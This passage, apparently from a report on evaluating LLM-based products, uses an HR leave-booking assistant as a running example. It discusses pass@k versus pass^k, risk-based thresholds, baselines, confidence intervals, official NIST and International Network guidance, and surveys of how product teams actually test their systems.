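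Zhou and colleagues found that coding assistants asked to write such checks without special guidance produced more than 12 metrics per agent, many of them about speed and text length. Some planned a careful rubric and then wrote code that only counted keywords. Only 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results the first time. EvalAgent's instructions raised this to 65%.

Because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, evaluators report success over several tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. *Pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

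$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, three tries give

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7^3 = 0.343.$$

The same agent can therefore have a reported success rate of 97% with pass@k or 34% with pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run three attempts at a piece of code, test them and keep the one that works. An employee who books leave gets one attempt and may not notice that it failed. The company wants every employee's booking to work, so pass^k is more relevant there.

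In practice nobody knows $p$. Evaluators run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over all tasks. With 7 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, the estimates for that task are 0.99 and 0.29. The averaging matters. If an agent always succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, its average success rate is 0.7 and both measures also equal 0.7. Such an agent is reliable within known limits, and the company could send the other 30% of requests to a person. An agent that fails at random is harder to work around. Chong and colleagues report the best of several tries for their own metrics, which conceals this difference, and they add a separate analysis of how much results vary.

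*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict for such tests, "inconclusive". If an agent has to succeed 80% of the time and manages 7 tries out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the result is inconclusive and the team should run more tries. Bhardwaj calculates that it takes about 100 tries per task to detect a ten-point drop reliably. That is right for an agent that used to succeed about 90% of the time, but by the standard formula, one that used to succeed 70% of the time needs about 190.

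Trying each of 50 tasks 100 times takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that complex runs cost $5 to $15 each, so testing every change to the agent would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost about three cents each, which would bring the same test to around $150. In those experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of tries by 78%. For a leave assistant with short conversations, running each booking task a hundred times is probably affordable, and the HR officers' time for labeling the judge's validation sample may well cost more.

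## Turning scores into judgments

Suppose the leave assistant gets 85 of its 100 test questions right. The HR manager wants to know whether employees can start using it on Monday, and the score alone isn't enough to decide that. The team also needs a criterion for how many correct replies are enough, and a comparison, such as how often employees find the right answer without the assistant. It has to know how much luck could have affected the score, and it needs a reason to believe the assistant will do as well on employees' own questions as on the test.

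Many teams have no criterion for judging a score. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining what to measure or what counted as good. One practitioner was unsure whether "40% is good or bad". A bigger test would have made that figure more precise, but it would not have settled whether the figure was good.

### Setting a threshold

As with pay disputes, the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose employees ask the assistant when the HR office is open and how much parental leave they can take. An employee given the wrong opening time wastes a walk across the site, but one given the wrong leave entitlement may plan around weeks of paid leave that don't exist or miss the deadline for giving notice.

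Let $p$ be the share of correct replies, $b$ the time that a correct reply saves compared with asking HR, and $c$ the cost of a wrong reply in working time. On average, the assistant does more good than harm if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Some invented figures show how much the result can vary.

| | Office opening hours | Parental leave entitlement |
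|---|---|---|
| A correct reply saves | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| A wrong reply costs | 20 minutes | 40 hours |
| Share of correct replies needed to break even | 80% | 98.8% |

With 85% correct replies, the assistant is good enough for opening hours and far from good enough for parental leave.

The formula still depends on value judgments. Somebody has to decide that a lost entitlement is worth 40 hours, and if the HR manager puts it at 80, the assistant must get 99.4% right. The formula also assumes that half an hour saved for each of 80 employees makes up for 40 hours lost by one. A manager who rejects that assumption might send every question about parental leave to a person, however high the score. It also matters who chooses the figures, because the company gains when fewer people phone HR, but the employee loses the leave if the assistant gets the answer wrong.

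The threshold can fall if a person checks the replies. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers to draft government guidance, argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting people but inadequate for working alone. If HR officers read the replies about parental leave first and catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, the average time lost to a wrong reply falls from 40 hours to four, and the break-even share falls to 89%. This calculation leaves out the time the officers spend checking, and it assumes that they don't let well-written mistakes through.

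The consequences of errors also affect which metric needs a threshold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A company that fears missing strong candidates would prioritize recall, while one that wants to filter out unqualified applicants would prioritize precision.

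The document advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they run anything. Setting thresholds in advance also makes sense, because a team that sees a score of 85% before discussing what is acceptable may well settle on 85%.

### Choosing a comparison

A score is easier to judge against a baseline. Suppose 40% of the employees who consult the assistant then book the right leave without contacting HR. If only 15% managed this with the company's old search page, the assistant is a big improvement. But if 70% managed it with a printed summary of the rules, the summary works better than the assistant. The International Network likewise says that a baseline such as human performance can show whether a benchmark score of 10% is strong or poor.

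A baseline can also change the criterion. The break-even shares in the table assume that HR officers never make mistakes. If they get only 95% of questions about parental leave right, and their mistakes cost employees as much as the assistant's do, the assistant breaks even when it gets 0.95 × 98.8%, or about 94%, of them right.

The International Network adds that baselines should themselves be statistically robust. If the 95% came from 38 correct answers out of 40, the officers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. The break-even share would then be between 82% and 97%, too wide a range for deciding whether to launch.

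QUEST, the health-care framework, includes a comparison with current practice. Comparing language models only with each other can identify the better model without showing whether it does as well as a hospital's staff. Tam and colleagues found comparisons between language models in 29 of the studies they reviewed.

The most direct comparison is an uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with the system than with what they use now. For the leave assistant, the company could give half of a group of employees the assistant and the other half only the handbook, then check the leave that each half books. This takes longer than running a test set.

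### Confidence intervals

If the team drew another 100 questions from the same source, the assistant might get 81 or 88 right instead of 85. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests. Rearranging the earlier formula for the number of test questions gives a rough interval for a pass rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ questions:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

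For 85 correct replies out of 100, the margin is 7 points, so the interval runs from 78% to 92%. Suppose the old version of the assistant got 80% right on a different set of 100 questions. The margin for the difference between the versions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.105.$$

The new version could therefore be anywhere from 5.5 points worse to 15.5 points better. The team would need about 900 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference. The International Network recommends this calculation, called a power analysis, for checking whether a benchmark has enough questions.

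According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for comparing models, a two-point gap is frequently within the noise even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions. People still report such gaps as progress, even though all the library's statistical methods have been available for decades.

These intervals are also valid only if the scoring is right. If an LLM judge did the scoring, the team has to correct the pass rate for the judge's mistakes, which makes the interval wider.

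### Using the same questions for both versions

McNemar's test, described earlier, requires both versions to answer the same questions. Using the same questions also narrows the margin of error, because neither version can score higher just by getting an easier set.

Suppose both versions answer 78 of the questions correctly and 13 wrongly. The new version alone gets seven right and the old version alone gets two right, so the totals are still 85 and 80. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that only the new and only the old version gets right, the difference and its margin are

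$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{n_1+n_2-\frac{(n_1-n_2)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives a difference of 5 points, plus or minus 5.8. The margin is little more than half as wide as before, but the versions could still be equally good. With 400 shared questions and the same proportions, the margin would be 2.9 points, and the team could be fairly confident that the new version is better. With two separate sets of 400, the margin would be 5.3 points, and the team could not be confident of that.

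### What repeated runs can show

The benefit of asking each question several times depends on what the team wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a February 2026 report, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions.

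Suppose the assistant always answers 80 of its 100 questions correctly, always fails on 10, and gets the remaining 10 right half the time. Its average score is 85%. The margins are as follows.

| | Margin for these 100 questions | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each question once | 3.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Each question ten times | 1.0 point | 6.4 points |

Running these 100 questions ten times makes the estimate for them three times as precise but barely improves the estimate for similar questions. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would require the same number of replies but reduce the margin of error for similar questions to 2.2 points.

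An easy mistake is to treat the ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results. That also gives a margin of 2.2 points, which is too wide if the score describes only those 100 questions and much too narrow if it describes similar questions too. Standard errors determine the margins, and *evalci* cites work by Miller in which correctly calculated standard errors were more than three times as large as the ones people usually report.

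Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a prompt edit has broken anything on the test set. The team needs generalized accuracy to decide whether to launch, because employees will ask questions that aren't in the test set.

More runs don't make the assistant more consistent. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for evaluating software-engineering tools, requires evaluators to describe average quality, stability from run to run, and the uncertainty of the estimate separately. After a thousand runs, the leave assistant's team would know its average on the test questions almost exactly, but employees who asked one of the ten unstable questions would still get a wrong answer half the time.

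### When a test finds no harmful replies

The formula for the margin breaks down when nothing goes wrong. If none of 130 replies is harmful, it gives a harm rate of 0% with a margin of zero, as if the test had proved the assistant perfectly safe. The team should instead look for the highest harm rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result:

$$(1-r)^{130} = 0.05, \qquad r \approx 0.023.$$

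A test that finds no harmful replies among 130 is therefore compatible with a harmful-reply rate of up to 2.3%. If employees ask 5,000 questions a year, that could mean about 114 harmful replies. Dividing three by the number of replies tested approximates this upper limit, so the team would need about 3,000 replies, none of them harmful, to lower it to 0.1%.

By the same calculation, the team would need about 240 questions on parental leave, all answered correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the assistant gets at least 98.8% of such questions right. A general test set of 100 questions might contain five on that topic.

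### Averages and single scores

A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that her team chose the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number". The team could have presented precision and recall separately, but she said this wouldn't help people understand. Her colleagues didn't need to know what an F1 score was to see whether it rose or fell.

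This argument is reasonable, because a manager given 17 scores may ignore them all, and a developer can pick one that has improved. But people can recognize a number without being able to interpret it. An interviewee who worked on legal research said that a rise from 80% to 95% might be a technical achievement, but that it was unclear how it related to users' experience.

A single score can also rank the more dangerous system higher. Suppose the team tests two versions on 900 questions about opening hours and 100 about parental leave, and applies the same costs as above.

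| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies about opening hours | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong replies about parental leave | 0 | 10 |
| Correct overall | 94% | 97% |
| Total cost of the mistakes | 20 hours | 407 hours |

Version B has the higher score, but its mistakes cost employees about 20 times as much.

Princeton University researchers object that accuracy scores for AI agents count returning a result in the wrong format and deleting a company's database equally, as one failure each. They recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, along with the average. They add that engineers of safety-critical systems may prefer frequent harmless failures to rare disastrous ones.

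Averaging different qualities creates a similar problem. If the assistant scores 4.8 for clarity, 4.9 for empathy, 4.7 for relevance, 4.8 for usefulness and 2.8 for accuracy, it averages 4.4 out of 5 despite its low accuracy. QUEST avoids this by scoring each dimension separately. A team that wants a composite score has to choose weights, and an unweighted average is also a choice, because it counts empathy as much as accuracy.

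NIST is still working on these problems in its own index, CoRIx, which it used in a pilot evaluation. It plans to explore weighting the indicators and is developing ways to carry the uncertainty of individual measurements through to the final result.

The leave assistant's team could attach a condition to its overall score, reporting 94% correct overall with no wrong replies to 100 questions about parental leave. Managers can follow this as easily as a single number, and it prevents good replies about opening hours from making up for bad ones about parental leave. However, by the calculation for tests with no errors, the true error rate for parental leave could still be as high as 3%.

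### From the test to real use

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the questions and replies the team sampled, not for error from a test set that differs from real use.

Suppose the assistant gets 95% of questions right when the handbook covers them and 45% when it doesn't. The handbook covers nine in ten of the team's 1,000 test questions, so the assistant scores 90%, with a margin of error of less than two points. If the handbook covers only six in ten of the questions employees ask, the assistant will get 75% of those right. The margin of error is calculated correctly, but it applies to a different mix of questions from the one employees ask. More test questions from the same source would shrink the margin without bringing the score closer to 75%.

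The team therefore needs an argument for *external validity*, the degree to which test results hold in real conditions. The International Network advises evaluators to approximate the way people will use a system, including the style of interaction and the complexity of the tasks. For the leave assistant, the team might make three claims that a colleague can check: the questions came from last year's emails to HR, part-time staff make up the same share of the test as of the workforce, and the test ran on the same documents employees will use.

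Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges how much depends on this step. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. Readers may take the phrase to mean that the model will do less harm in the world, a much larger claim. The score supports that claim only if the evaluations resemble what people will ask the model to do.

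### What official guidance prescribes

NIST has written the most detailed official guidance on these questions, although part of it is still in draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, as an initial public draft open for comment until March 31. The draft is voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. It covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

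According to the comment by Princeton University researchers, the draft recommends that evaluators estimate the uncertainty that comes from variation between replies to the same question and from the choice of questions. It warns that the analysis may not account for other influences, such as the format of the prompt. Evaluators should also qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The draft describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

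For the leave assistant, a qualified claim might read: "In March, the assistant answered 85% of 100 emailed questions correctly (95% interval 78% to 92%), using the current handbook. The test included only five questions about parental leave." This is less impressive than "85% accurate", but it lets the HR manager see that the test hardly covered parental leave, the riskiest topic.

The Princeton researchers support the draft but want it to treat reliability as a goal separate from accuracy. By reliability they mean consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, and how well an agent can predict its own failures. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They used five per task in their own research. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google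 and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

They call these findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently. Either way, a team that switches its assistant to a more accurate model needs repeated runs to find out whether the replies have also become more consistent.

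NIST's report on statistical models, AI 800-3, goes further into the mathematics. It recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple model of this kind, the chance $p_{ij}$ that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on the system's ability $a_i$ and the question's difficulty $d_j$:

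$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j.$$

A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3.

NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the statistical model fits the data well, the method gives estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals. It can also show differences between benchmarks with similar average scores. The tested models scored about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. When a question was repeated, they were more consistently right or wrong on the tables than on the fallacies. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. HR officers may be equally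 poor at guessing which questions will be hard for an assistant.

The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average, although it offers some ways to check them. A company with one assistant and 100 questions has much less data than NIST had, so it may gain little from the method. It can still easily state which accuracy it means.

Other bodies have built on AI 800-2 without waiting for a final version. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the International Network's best-practice document in July. That document refers readers to the January draft of AI 800-2 for more detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), describes its reporting proposals as consistent with both AI 800-2 and the Network's document.

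All this guidance is mainly about benchmarks. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, is closer to the needs of a product team. It describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments, starting from their objectives, to measure a system's real-world effects. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes its definition of reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a specification from two international standards bodies. Under that definition, an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A team can't apply this definition until it has decided what it requires of the system. NIST also plans to draft a voluntary standard on AI testing and evaluation and propose it to a standards organization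 led by the private sector.

### What the frameworks leave to the team

For each of the four things a team needs to interpret a score, the table compares QUEST, the Ragas formulas described earlier and the official guidance.

| | Criterion | Comparison | Uncertainty | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | The team sets criteria for success in advance | Existing solutions; the team chooses which | Minimum numbers of outputs and raters, and help with choosing statistical tests; the team decides whether to report intervals | A separate evaluation for each use, with raters who resemble the users |
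| Ragas formulas | Left to the team | Left to the team | Left to the team | Depends on the team's questions |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) and AI 800-3 | The team defines its objectives | Tests that allow meaningful comparison between models | Intervals that reflect both the choice of questions and the variation between replies | Realistic conditions and qualified claims |
| International Network | Interpretation of results is out of scope | Human or AI baselines, where they suit the purpose | Power analysis | Realistic conditions and a stated link to real applications |

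The frameworks offer the least help with setting the criterion. QUEST gives one numerical pass mark, a kappa of 0.7, but it applies to agreement between raters, not to the quality of the model's output. In the QUEST example about emergency-room notes, Tam and colleagues call accuracy "paramount" and have the committee send its final report to the hospital's managers. If the report gives a mean accuracy of 4.3 out of 5, the managers still have to decide whether that is safe.

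A general framework can't responsibly give every product the same threshold, as the figures for opening hours and parental leave show. But it could describe how to set one, by having teams list the possible mistakes, ask the people who would suffer from them how bad they are, and write down the threshold before the test. Without such a procedure, a team may accept the default in its software, such as the pass mark of 3 out of 5 in Microsoft's groundedness tool, and never consider the harm a wrong reply about parental leave could do.

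## How far product teams use the frameworks

The default pass mark in Microsoft's groundedness tool affects a product only if its developers run the tool. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because few companies publish how they evaluate what they sell. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who build such products, and read the tests in projects with public code. Their results seem to conflict. The share of practitioners who have a language model check their system's output is 16% in one study and 52% in another. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as use.

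### Naming, running and following a framework

Saying that the leave assistant's team "uses" a framework could mean three things. The team may *name* the framework, for instance in a report to managers. It may *run* the framework's software, for instance by having Ragas score 200 replies every night. Or it may *follow* the framework's prescriptions, which for QUEST would mean setting criteria in advance, training raters, measuring their agreement and comparing the assistant with current practice.

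A team can use one part of a framework without the others. A developer can run Ragas every night even if nobody has decided what faithfulness score is good enough. Two HR officers might write down what a good reply contains, rate ten replies as a trial, discuss their differences and then rate a hundred more. They would be following much of QUEST's procedure, even if they had never heard of it.

Naming a framework is the weakest evidence that a team used it, because the name can be added after the work is done. Suppose one team picks seven of QUEST's 17 dimensions and defines each before it sees any replies. Another team rates its replies for "quality" and "tone", then writes up "quality" under QUEST's accuracy and "tone" under empathy. Both reports can cite QUEST and print a table of its dimensions, but only the first team used QUEST to decide what to measure. Readers can tell the two apart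 only if the reports state whether each team chose its QUEST dimensions before or after rating the replies.

Researchers also have to look for each kind of use in a different place. They can find mentions of a framework's name in reports and conversations, and signs of its software in code. To find out whether a team follows its procedure, they need an account of what people did and when, which takes a long interview or an unusually detailed paper.

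### The methods that practitioners mention

Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each about how they evaluated their products, including the tools and resources they used. Seven of the practitioners worked for organizations with more than 500 people, and two for organizations with fewer than five. The researchers sorted the answers into ten practices.

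| Practice | Practitioners (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | "Hammering" the system to see how it fails |
| Collecting users' feedback | 17 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons |
| Working with experts | 15 | Lawyers check legal accuracy |
| Automated tests | 13 | BLEU or ROUGE scores |
| Deriving qualities to assess from what people notice | 14 | Concentrating on three or four qualities |
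| Choosing metrics for practical reasons | 14 | An F1 score that colleagues can follow |
| Turning informal tests into reusable ones | 11 | An internal test platform |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 | Workshops |
| Documenting methods | 6 | Cards that define each metric |
| Arguing for evaluation within the company | 10 | Getting involved early in a project |

Van der Maden and colleagues cite QUEST as an example of an evaluation framework, but their examples for the ten practices don't include QUEST, Ragas or DeepEval. They do include system-theoretic process analysis (a method from safety engineering) and a questionnaire about user experience.

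One data scientist explained how that method works. The team first lists what must not happen and the hazards that could lead to it. It then turns these into product requirements and links every test to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product has broken. For the leave assistant, the unwanted event might be that an employee loses leave because of a wrong date. A requirement could then be that every reply about carrying over leave gives the current deadline, and a test would check for it. This practitioner named a published method and described following it, but the method was not designed for language models.

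The absence of framework names is only weak evidence that nobody used the frameworks. A developer who runs Ragas may describe it to an interviewer as checking whether answers are grounded, and one of the listed examples is a check of this kind by an LLM judge.

Survey figures on "framework" use can be misread too, because developers also use the word for software that helps them build a product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that companies had already deployed. In its survey, 61% of the agents relied on a ready-made framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph. These are tools for building agents, so the figure doesn't measure the use of evaluation frameworks. It may not be typical of how teams build agents either. Pan and colleagues also examined 20 agents through interviews, and only three of those teams used an outside framework.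 Two others had started with one and replaced it with their own code.

### Automatic scores and LLM judges

People who worked on natural language generation (NLG), or software that writes text, already used a lot of evaluation software before ChatGPT appeared. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022) is the earliest of the studies and serves as a baseline. The researchers interviewed practitioners, then ran a survey to see how widely the themes from the interviews applied.

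According to van der Maden and colleagues, the baseline study had 18 interviewees and 61 survey respondents. Of the respondents, 54% favored using as many metrics as possible, although they knew the metrics had limitations. One practitioner described an "in-between phase" of using everything they could find. But most of the sample were academics, and 77% evaluated their systems mainly to report results in papers. Researchers may please a reviewer by adding another metric, but product teams have to maintain each metric they add and explain it to managers. The 54% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for product teams, even for 2022.

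The practitioners in the 2025 interviews instead chose fewer metrics. Thirteen described automated tests of some kind. Seven had consulted public benchmarks or leaderboards to help choose a model, and four had used older metrics such as F1, BLEU or ROUGE. None reported running a full benchmark suite such as MMLU to evaluate a product, but this is hardly a failing because such suites test only the model.

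Only three of the 19 participants (16%) used LLM judges on their products. One checked whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the retrieved text, and another scored outputs for truthfulness and completeness. The count probably depends on whom the researchers interviewed, since a designer or a marketing manager may not know which evaluations the engineers run. Two of the four software engineers used LLM judges, compared with one of the other 15 participants.

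The figure was much higher at Microsoft. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people there who were building features on language models. They then sent a survey to 12,878 employees. They couldn't tell exactly who worked on such features, so they included everyone who had contributed to a code repository that contained some. They received 332 responses, and 182 respondents reached the section about language models.

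In that survey, 50.6% of respondents had adopted LLM judges for qualities such as fluency. Nahar and colleagues counted anyone who had tried a technique as an adopter, whether they would recommend it, had found it somewhat useful, or had not found it useful, so someone who tried a judge once and gave it up would count. Only 3.3% had tried judges without finding them useful, so excluding them would change the total very little. But the survey results don't show how many of the rest still used one regularly. The interviews give some support to the adoption figure, since nine of the twelve product teams used LLM judges for at least one feature.

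Microsoft had built frameworks to help its teams set up LLM judges, and these had an adoption rate of 15.4%. If that figure and the share who had tried LLM judges refer to the same respondents, at most three in ten of those who had tried LLM judges had used the company's frameworks for them. By comparison, 57% of respondents had defined custom metrics, often by brainstorming with colleagues and consulting experts such as linguists.

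Pan and colleagues report that 52% of deployed agents had LLM judges, apparently in close agreement with Microsoft, but the figure comes from just 31 answers to a multiple-choice question. Respondents could tick any methods built into their system that gave them confidence in its output. The model-based group contained six methods, including using an LLM judge, comparing the answers of different models and asking the same model several times. Pan and colleagues call the 52% "model-based" in one place and "LLM-as-a-judge" in another. If it is the total for the group, the share with an LLM judge could be a good deal lower.

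The 16% rate is the share of people who said they used an LLM judge, 51% is the share who had ever tried one, and 52% is the share of systems that contained some model-based check. The rates also come from different companies and periods, so comparing them does not show that LLM judges are spreading.

These rates also don't measure how well teams use judges. Nahar and colleagues found teams using them for tasks where a simpler test would have been more reliable, such as checking whether generated code had valid syntax. Among the in-depth cases that Pan and colleagues studied, every team with a judge combined it with human review. In two of them, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed all the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The random sample is important because if HR officers saw only the low-confidence replies, they would never find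 the wrong deadlines that the judge had passed with high confidence.

### Checking by hand

People still do much of the checking themselves. Van der Maden and colleagues report that *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* found 71% of participants trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. In the survey at Microsoft, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing.

Nahar and colleagues give the Microsoft figure of 76.6% as a share of respondents, but Van der Maden and colleagues describe it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. An engineer who reads ten replies before each release is included in the 76.6%, even if this takes an hour a month. Nahar and colleagues also found that 36.3% of respondents reported that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues reverse this result, writing that only 36.3%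 have proper mechanisms, which implies that nearly two-thirds of respondents reported the problem. Both papers report that 46.5% of respondents said teams choose their metrics ad hoc.

The vibe checks in the 2025 interviews are the least formal kind of manual checking. A developer tries the system, forms an impression and decides whether it feels right. Only three of the 12 people who described such checks could explain at all clearly what they did. But some checks called vibe checks were quite systematic.

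A designer working on a creative writing assistant kept what she called a "gigantic spreadsheet". She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, marked each result out of ten for how much it sounded like that character speaking, and compared the marks to see which prompt did best. The marks were her own opinion, and she considered the result to be based on vibes. Her method still meets the definition of an evaluation framework, which requires only a quality, a way to measure it and a way to read the results. She probably wouldn't have mentioned it if someone had asked which framework she used.

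A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement used vibe checks as the first stage of evaluation. He wrote a few prompts by hand to learn what to look for in the responses. He then generated many more responses, varying the prompts, the models and settings such as temperature, and exported them to a spreadsheet for users to rate. The leave assistant's developers could do the same by trying a dozen questions themselves before asking HR officers to rate a hundred replies.

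Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Their survey ran from July 28 to October 29, 2025, and drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or on trial with real users. The question about checking methods was in an optional second part, and only 31 people with deployed agents answered it. Of these, 74% selected at least one human method, such as expert review or deliberate attempts to make the system fail, 52% selected model-based methods, and 42% selected rule-based checks, such as tests of grammar or of rules specific to a profession.

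Respondents could tick as many methods as they liked and weren't asked which they relied on most, so their answers don't support the word "primarily". A team that ran thousands of automatic checks a day and had an expert look at five replies a month would have ticked both boxes.

The small number of answers adds further doubt. If the 31 respondents were a random sample, the true share with human checks could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Even the lead of human over model-based methods is unsure. The percentages correspond to 23 people who ticked human methods and 16 who ticked model-based ones. Pan and colleagues report that 39% combined the two, which would be 12 people. That leaves 11 with only human checks and four with only model-based checks. If both kinds were equally common, an exact version of McNemar's test gives a probability of about 12% for a split at least that uneven:

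$$2 \times \frac{\binom{15}{11}+\binom{15}{12}+\binom{15}{13}+\binom{15}{14}+\binom{15}{15}}{2^{15}} \approx 0.12.$$

Pan and colleagues also didn't sample respondents at random. They found them through events about AI agents, an online course and professional networks, and acknowledge that people in their own circles are probably overrepresented. They ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

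The question also mixed evaluation with supervision. It covered methods built into the system, which could include having a person approve each action before the agent carries it out. In one of the in-depth cases, the agent recommended a step and an engineer performed it. If an HR officer had to approve every booking by the leave assistant, its developer could tick "expert review" even if no one had measured how often the assistant was right.

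The teams interviewed in depth brought in experts during development to create test cases and validate responses, and after launch they often kept a person in charge of the final decision. Together with the Microsoft survey and the 2025 interviews, this makes it fairly safe to say that manual checking is widespread. It is still unclear how important it is compared with automatic checking.

### How many of the prescribed steps teams take

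These researchers asked about several things that the frameworks prescribe, but none of them checked which steps of a framework such as QUEST each team had followed.

The guide by Rudd and colleagues begins with a dataset of test questions. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, 15 had no benchmark set (a test set with expected outputs). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the running system, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the five teams that built their own sets, one started from scratch and had experts label the answers, and four used existing material such as logs and support tickets.

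The paper reports 15 of 20 teams as "75%", but each team accounts for five percentage points, and the researchers deliberately chose the cases for variety. Fifteen of the 20 teams came from well-established organizations, so a lack of resources is unlikely to explain all of the result. Pan and colleagues also describe a pattern in several fields, where teams write a "golden" set of questions and answers, collect real interactions and expand the set with experts' help. This is close to what Rudd and colleagues recommend. The pattern is consistent with 15 teams having no set only if it comes mainly from the five teams that had one, or if others were still working toward one.

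QUEST also prescribes comparing an LLM system with the organization's current practice. In the survey of deployed agents, 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or human work, and 26% reported that no alternative existed. The remaining 35% or so had made no formal comparison, though an alternative may have existed.

The Microsoft survey shows how many people had tried some of the steps that make automatic evaluation dependable.

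| Step | Share who had tried it |
|---|---|
| Combining subjective and objective metrics | 54.4% |
| Setting common standards for evaluation within the team | 48.7% |
| Accepting a range of correct outputs instead of one | 43.3% |
| Comparing versions in A/B tests | 36.7% |
| Writing clear rubrics and scoring rules | 33.8% |
| Running automatic evaluations on a schedule | 29.6% |

A smaller share had set up clear rubrics than had tried LLM judges (50.6%). If both percentages describe the same group, at least a third of the people who had tried a judge had not set up clear rubrics, even though the basic instructions for using one include this step.

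Microsoft required teams to get approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before releasing any feature built on a language model. The board confirmed that the team had carried out the company's standard checks, and the team had to apply again after a major change, such as a switch to another model. All the interviewed teams also released new features to a small group of users first. Far more teams met these requirements than used the company's optional evaluation tools, although the board's approval doesn't show that the checks measured the right thing.

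Only 55.9% of respondents reported safety evaluations, although every feature had to pass the board's review. Some respondents may have worked on features that weren't ready for release, and others may have left the safety checks to a colleague. Because Nahar and colleagues surveyed individuals, their percentages may well be lower than the share of teams that take a given step.

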